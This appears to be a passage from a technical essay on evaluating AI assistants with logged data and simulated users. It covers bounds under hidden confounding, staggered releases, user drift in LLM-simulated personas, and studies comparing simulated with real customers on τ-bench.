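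*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes applications to sepsis treatment and a trial with autistic children. Comparisons between policies remained informative up to a limit above 5 on Rosenbaum's scale when hidden causes could affect only one decision, but the limit fell to about 1.5 when they could affect every decision. A developer who can show that staff could intervene at only one point in each chat can therefore draw conclusions from comparisons despite much stronger hidden causes.

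Tan's 2025 extension of his model sets a limit for each step and allows hidden causes to last from one step to the next. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) also uses the marginal sensitivity model to derive bounds for treatments that vary over time, and applies them to victimisation and offending.

Another approach is to limit how long hidden causes last instead of how strong they are. Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, assume that a hidden factor affects one action and the situation that follows it, and has no direct effect after that. They then calculate the worst and best cases for the last step and work backwards, without needing Λ.

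For example, suppose a plan has two steps, each with a propensity of 0.7. After the first step, half of the customers who received the planned action are calm and half are annoyed. In the log, the success rate among those who then receive the second planned action is 90% for calm customers and 50% for annoyed ones. The ordinary bounds on the whole plan's success rate are 34% and 85%. They cover the possibilities that every customer who left the plan at the first step would have failed under it and that every one would have succeeded.

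Under the new assumption, the plan's first step would at worst have annoyed all of those customers, and annoyed customers succeed at least 35% of the time (0.7 × 50%). This raises the lower bound on the whole plan's success rate to 45%. The same reasoning for calm customers lowers the upper bound to 83%.

The assumption fits temporary influences. Alvarez and Ferrando give the example of a sudden flare-up of symptoms and contrast it with chronic frailty, which would continue to affect later stages. A customer's hurry while writing one message might fit, but the habitual impatience of customers in the support example would not, because it affects every step. Alvarez and Ferrando also treat the log's distribution as known, so a developer would still have to add margins of error.

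### What a staggered release adds

Developers often release a change to some accounts before others. If chance decides the order, the release date can act as an instrument, meaning something that changes which action users receive but is unrelated to the hidden causes and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose the company makes its assistant readier to hand over chats and turns this on for a random half of its accounts in March and for the rest in April. The March log might look like this:

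| | Accounts with the change | Accounts still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Handed over | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| Solved by staff | 3,400 | 2,200 |
| Bounds on handing over every chat | 68% to 78% | 44% to 94% |

The totals are the same as in the company's original log, which was consistent with any figure from 56% to 86%. But because the company chose the accounts at random, the true figure must be the same for both halves, apart from chance variation, so it must lie in both ranges. That leaves 68% to 78%, which rules out the forecasts of 60% and 80%. The company got this result without randomising any handovers or assuming anything about the strength of hidden causes.

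The log also shows that hidden causes are at work. Without them, staff would solve the same share of the chats they receive in both halves, but they solved 76% in one and 88% in the other. If the company applies the same confounding limit to both halves, Λ must be at least about 2.8 to fit these numbers. With Λ at 3, the bounds narrow to 76% and 77%. Such a narrow range is suspect because it mostly reflects how close the assumed limit is to contradicting the data.

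Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen give an example that combines an instrument with a limit. The instrument is random assignment, which raises the share of people who take a treatment from 30% to 70%. With the instrument alone, the effect of treatment lies between −12 and +48 percentage points. With a limit of 1.6 alone, it lies between −5 and +32. With both, it lies between +13 and +29, so only the combination shows that the treatment helps. This range is narrower than the overlap of the other two because the limit applies within each assigned group before the analyst compares the groups.

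A staggered release is also useful for new models, if users can choose whether to switch. Accounts still waiting have no access to the new model, so their logs record the results of leaving everyone on the old one. Logs from accounts with access give bounds on the results of moving everyone to the new one, and the width of those bounds is the share of users in these accounts who don't switch. Before the release, the bounds would have run from 0 to 1.

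All this depends on how the company carries out the release. If it starts with volunteers or its most loyal customers, the two halves differ from the start. If early accounts also receive training or a discount, the release date affects the outcome through those too. If the additional handovers in March lengthen the queue for everyone, the accounts still waiting for the release no longer show how handovers normally turn out.

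### Learning to compute the bounds

The bounds above have simple formulas, but bounds for more complicated systems, with several actions and partly known causal links, usually require a separate derivation or a slow numerical search. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) instead trains a neural network on artificial data from randomly generated causal systems with known answers. Given a new dataset, the network returns a distribution over possible answers. With enough data and ideal training, the range of that distribution matches the narrowest correct bounds.

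Tests of the network have so far covered only systems with two yes-or-no variables. With 100 observations, its intervals had an average width of 0.67 and took 9 milliseconds to compute, while a standard sampling method's averaged 0.71 and took more than a second. With 400 observations, both methods averaged 0.63. The network's intervals always contained the right answer, except with ten observations, when they contained it 99% of the time.

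The network is faster than the formulas but doesn't add coverage, because it approximates the same bounds. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data, so with finite data its interval could be slightly too narrow, and the test would then reject correct forecasts more often than it should. A developer who has an exact formula should therefore use it, and should check the network on cases with known answers before relying on it elsewhere.

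## Do simulated users respond as real people would?

When the logs don't cover a situation, a developer may have to rely on simulated users. The support company could have a language model play 10,000 customers, hand each one over to simulated staff, and count how many problems were solved. The count is useful only if simulated customers react to a handover as real ones would.

An early shopping experiment gave reason to doubt that simulated users respond as real people would. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o-mini to play a shopper who sees one of 40 supermarket products and decides whether to buy it. They varied each price from zero to twice the normal level and put the same questions to about 1,000 people. The people bought less as prices rose, but the simulated shoppers bought most at mid-range prices, even when the researchers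 left out the price of zero.

Gui and Toubia also had the model fill in facts that the experiment was supposed to hold constant. When they raised the product's price, the model also raised the price the shopper had paid last time and the price of a competing product. These prices do go together in ordinary life, because an expensive shop charges more for everything. But in the experiment, this meant that raising the price also changed which kind of shop the simulated shopper was in and what they had paid before.

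The researchers blame the ambiguous prompt. "The product costs $5. Would you buy it?" can refer to a price an experimenter has set or one the shopper happens to find. The two readings have different answers, but the model receives the same text for both, so it must get at least one wrong, however capable it is.

### One persona, two people

In May 2026, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this finding to give a general account of the problem, which they call user drift. In their example, a language model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may fill in the missing details to make him a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, or someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. The second coach could then get a higher satisfaction score because it is better, or only because this version of the man is easier to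 please.

Let L be the persona in the prompt, and let x be a full description of a user, including everything that the persona leaves out. Let m(a, x) be the average outcome of such users under treatment a. A randomised experiment on people who fit the persona measures

average of Y(a) = sum over x of m(a, x) × P(x | L)

whereas a simulation tends to give

forecast for a = sum over x of m(a, x) × P(x | a, L)

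The formulas differ only in the last term. Real people have their traits before the treatment begins, so the mix of people is the same whichever treatment they receive. A language model infers the traits that the persona leaves out from both the persona and the treatment. It learned this from records in which people's traits influenced which treatment they received.

The 56% world shows how much this can matter. Staff there would solve the problems of 80% of the patient customers but none of the impatient ones. If the assistant alone would solve half the problems of either group, handing every chat to staff would raise the share of problems solved from 50% to 56%.

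Now suppose a simulator predicts exactly how each kind of customer responds, but has learned from the logs that patient customers get handovers and impatient ones don't. It therefore simulates a patient customer when the assistant hands over the chat and an impatient one when the assistant keeps it. It forecasts 80% with a handover and 50% without, a gain of 30 points. The extra 24 points come entirely from the change of population. Lin and colleagues prove that the simulated effect always equals the real effect plus a term for this change, which can make the effect look larger or smaller than it is.

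### A test that needs no outcomes

A developer can look for drift with negative controls, as Lin and colleagues do. These are facts about a user that the treatment can't change but that drift probably would. The support company could ask its simulated customers whether, before that day, they had ever closed a support chat because of a wait. In a real randomised experiment, the share who had would be the same with and without a handover, apart from chance.

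The researchers measure the difference between the two sets of answers with the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over answers z of |P(z | treatment 1, L) − P(z | treatment 0, L)|

The distance runs from 0, when the two sets of answers have the same distribution, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. If 10% of simulated customers say they left the chat when the assistant hands them over, and 50% say so when it keeps them, the distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4), or 0.4.

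This test can refute a simulator without logged outcomes, even for a treatment nobody has received. The real population has only one distribution of past behaviour, so if the simulator produces two different distributions, at least one of its simulated populations is wrong.

The test needs no logs, but it assumes that the treatment cannot change the trait or how people report it. It also assumes that the answers describe the same simulated person who produces the outcome, although Lin and colleagues ask about each in a separate copy of the conversation. A simulator can fail the test and still forecast the outcome correctly, because the trait that shifted may be irrelevant to the outcome. It can also pass despite drift, if the drift didn't affect the traits chosen for the test.

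The distance can also be above zero by chance. For a yes-or-no trait that half of users have, it averages about 0.10 with 30 runs under each treatment, and about 0.25 with five, even when there is no drift. A developer should therefore compare the measured distance with the distance between two batches of runs under the same treatment.

### Borders, books and films

Lin and colleagues ran three experiments on six models: two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini 3 Flash and the small Gemma-3-4B. At first, each persona contained only an age and a sex. Under each treatment, they ran most models 30 times on each of 100 personas, and Gemini five times on each of ten.

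In the survey experiment, the simulated person read one of two statements about immigration, one stressing border security and the other immigrants' contribution to the economy. The outcome was how much priority the person would give to reducing illegal immigration. The negative controls were race, citizenship, political party, ideology and five other policy questions. In the book and film experiments, a recommender either praised or criticized a title over several turns, and the simulated user then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. The negative controls were the same, except that whether the user had heard of the title before replaced the policy questions.

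The answers shifted with the treatment across models and datasets, but by very different amounts. Race and citizenship are the most convincing controls because a statement wouldn't change either in a real person. A statement about border security could change a real person's view of how urgent terrorism is, so a shift in that answer isn't clear evidence of drift.

Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from the context. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, which they expected to be weakest at this, hardly drifted in the film experiment. But Gemma-3-4B drifted most in the survey, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

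### Adding details to the persona

An obvious remedy is to describe each simulated user in more detail. Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users for further facts under both treatments, picked one answer at random for each persona and included it in the prompts for both treatments. They added two facts at a time, starting with general ones such as region and income and ending with answers to 20 questions chosen for the topic.

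In the survey, this reduced drift for most models. For Gemma-3 and Qwen3, however, drift rose as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status, and fell only once they added religion and then the targeted questions. Developers often build personas from the kind of general demographic facts that increased drift in these two models. In the book and film experiments, drift fell for many models but barely fell for GPT-OSS-20B. That model also refused many of the questions in some settings, which can hide drift.

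The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled. This suggests that drift had distorted the early estimates, but it isn't evidence that the final ones are right, because no real people took part for comparison. The two simulated groups could become more alike while still differing from real users.

Gui and Toubia compared their simulated shoppers with real people and found that adding detail reduced the error at first and then increased it. They began with 14 demographic facts and added psychological measures until they had 30 details in total. When they told simulated shoppers the price of a competing product, the shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers often don't check competitors' prices, but mentioning a fact in a prompt makes the model give it weight.

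They recommend telling the model about the experiment instead. In their revised prompt, they explain that the price was drawn at random and that the customer doesn't know this. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in the share of people who would buy at each price.

| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary prompt | Prompt explains the random prices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53 | 40 |
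| Trained on people's answers about other products | 13 | 11 |
| Trained on those answers and on unrelated Amazon purchases | 23 | 12 |

The new prompt helped every model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. It also changed the model's role from playing a customer to predicting what customers do, so the explanation of the random prices may not account for all of the prompt's benefit. Most of the improvement came from training on people's answers to randomly chosen prices, so a company that wants accurate simulated users may have to run experiments first. The last row shows that the explanation is most useful when a developer mixes experimental data with ordinary logs.

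### Real customers in place of simulated ones

Drift concerns the difference between two simulated groups. Other researchers have compared simulated users directly with people on τ-bench, a test of AI agents that handle customer-service requests. A language model normally plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the shop's or airline's database in the correct state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people in the United States. For *Lost in Simulation*, presented at the ACL conference, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

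| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to people | 165, airline and retail | 18, retail |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Agent's success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Agent's success with simulated users | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |
| Did the ranking of agents survive? | Not tested | Not tested |

In the larger study, most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was with people, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, while the GPT-4o simulator did so in 1%. The simulator was polite in 49% of turns, compared with 15% for people. It also tended to change its request when the agent made a mistake, where a person might have complained.

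One simulator can resemble people more closely than another yet predict an agent's success rate less accurately. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gaps between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. This average, the calibration error, was 8.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, about the same as the 8.1 points between different groups of people. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 62 out of 100 on the researchers' overall index of resemblance to people. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest on that index, at 76, but had a calibration error of 11.9 points.

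The program's verdict is also a poor guide to how users fared. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Either verdict could be wrong, since a customer can be mistaken about whether an order went through. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations, it gave the agent much higher ratings for seeming human than people did. Developers who want to forecast satisfaction therefore need to check the simulated ratings as well as the simulated messages.

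Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 31% of US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39% of US participants. These errors largely cancelled out, so the overall success rates differed by only five points, even though the calibration error was 15.1.

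Chance may explain part of this pattern. The researchers sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs and used the same results as the forecast, so a task with a true success rate of 31% would fail all five runs, and look impossible, about 16% of the time. Chance is a weaker explanation for the overestimate at 60%, because it would tend to pull the rate towards the average of about 50%, not below it.

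The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. The same agent's rate on all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed both the agent and the simulating model could mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in the agent.

The simulated users also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of White participants who spoke Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, but with 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, respectively. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A simulator can therefore seem accurate on average even when the agent serves a particular group poorly.

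Changing the prompt did not reliably fix these problems. When Seshadri and colleagues told simulated users to be less polite, the calibration error fell for Indian and Kenyan participants but rose for Nigerians and for speakers of Standard American English. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona that revealed information gradually, expressed doubt and showed frustration. The persona made GPT-5-mini less polite, as intended, but also made it about twice as hesitant as people and raised the calibration error from 18 to 29 points.

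All of these simulators are older than the best current models. Newer models may do better, but Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, generally more capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

### Training a model on the user's side

Developers train assistants to be clear, thorough and cooperative, but many users are none of these. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, therefore trained a model called UserLM-8b to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. They summarised what the user wanted in each of about 344,000 WildChat conversations, then trained the model to produce the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. The model also learned when to end a conversation, which simulated users often fail to do.

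As the assistant, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and mathematics problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when the new model, UserLM-8b, did. UserLM-8b stated the problem less directly and spread it over several messages, as real users often do. Naous and colleagues conclude that the lower figure is more realistic.

However, a harder test isn't necessarily more accurate. On τ-bench, UserLM-8b and three other models trained to imitate users or human conversation all produced success rates below the 63.6% that the agent achieved with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions. For example, UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, and it gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details per message as people did. Most general-purpose simulators in that study produced success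 rates above 63.6%.

Training on real conversations doesn't remove drift either. WildChat is a deployment log, so hidden causes may have shaped it too. A model trained on it could reproduce users' spelling, impatience and vague requests exactly and still infer a different person when the assistant changes. Lin and colleagues' test would show with little effort whether this happens, but they did not apply it to a model trained on real conversations.

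Realistic patience would be especially valuable to the support company, because simulated customers who always wait for a person would turn the 56% world into the 80% world. Google Research's *ConvApparel*, a dataset of conversations between people and AI systems, grew out of the observation that simulated users can be unusually patient and know too much about the subject.

### Comparing systems and finding failures

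Defenders of simulated users can accept all these errors and reply that a developer needs to know which of two systems is better and where each one fails, but seldom needs the exact success rate. If simulated users add 12 points to every system's score, the better system still scores higher.

This works only if the error is about the same for every system. Suppose one assistant solves 64% of people's problems, and another, which asks many more questions, solves 60% because some people lose patience. Simulated users who answer every question might add 5 points to the first score and 15 to the second. The scores would then be 69% and 75%, and the developer would choose the worse assistant. Drift especially threatens rankings because the assistant's own behaviour causes it, so the same persona can drift differently with each assistant.

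The two τ-bench studies can't show whether simulated users would rank agents as real people would, because people used only one agent in each. Zhou and colleagues repeated their work with a second agent, but to test whether the ranking of simulators held, which it largely did. They still recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then checking with people on a smaller set of tasks. That is sensible advice, but their results don't show that people would produce the same ranking of agents.

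Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested rankings directly in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They took 351 sessions in which people had worked with agents on web apps, games and similar projects. They had six simulators replay the users' part with new agents, then compared each simulator's ranking of the agents with a reference ranking. The simulator that came closest to the reference was not the one that most resembled the users, either as a group or individually. This gives the defenders some support, because it suggests that the best simulator for ranking agents needn't be the most lifelike.

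In the same study, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told some simulated users to excuse one agent's mistakes and praise its work, which changed the agents' scores and ranks. None of four earlier methods for evaluating simulators detected the favouritism. Three of the methods detected five or six of ten deliberate faults, and an adapted version of the measures from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. The team's new method detected all ten, but the team had also designed the faults.

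Evidence on treatment effects is similarly mixed. Gui and Toubia cite work on 70 US studies in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones but were too large. This favours using simulation to rank treatments. They also cite a comparison on 11 behavioural economics experiments, where simulation reproduced only about half of the effects. In the trials against finished A/B tests, simulators picked the winner only somewhat more often than simple rules did.

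Search engineers can also check whether a simulator reproduces the known quality ranking of a set of search systems, as Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sim4IA-Bench*. Their own benchmark instead scores how well simulators predict a user's next query, which tests how closely the simulators imitate a log. For simulators used in training, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which an assistant is trained with each simulator and people compare the assistants.

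The case for using simulated users to find failures is stronger because it requires no claim about how common a behavior or failure is. If a simulated customer writes something that a real one might write, and the assistant refunds the wrong order, the developer has found a real fault even if the simulated customer isn't typical. The developer can reproduce the fault by running the assistant on the same messages.

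Failures that simulation misses are harder to see. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. The human failures usually began with the user misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. A developer who fixed every fault that simulated users exposed could still have an agent that handles confused customers badly.

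A simulated ranking of two assistants is also less trustworthy when the gap between them is small. By the usual sample-size formula, checking with people whether one assistant solves 64% of problems and another 60% would take about 2,400 conversations with each, while a gap of 15 points would take fewer than 200. Developers are therefore most likely to skip the check when two systems are close, even though a small difference between the simulator's errors on the two systems is then enough to reverse their order.
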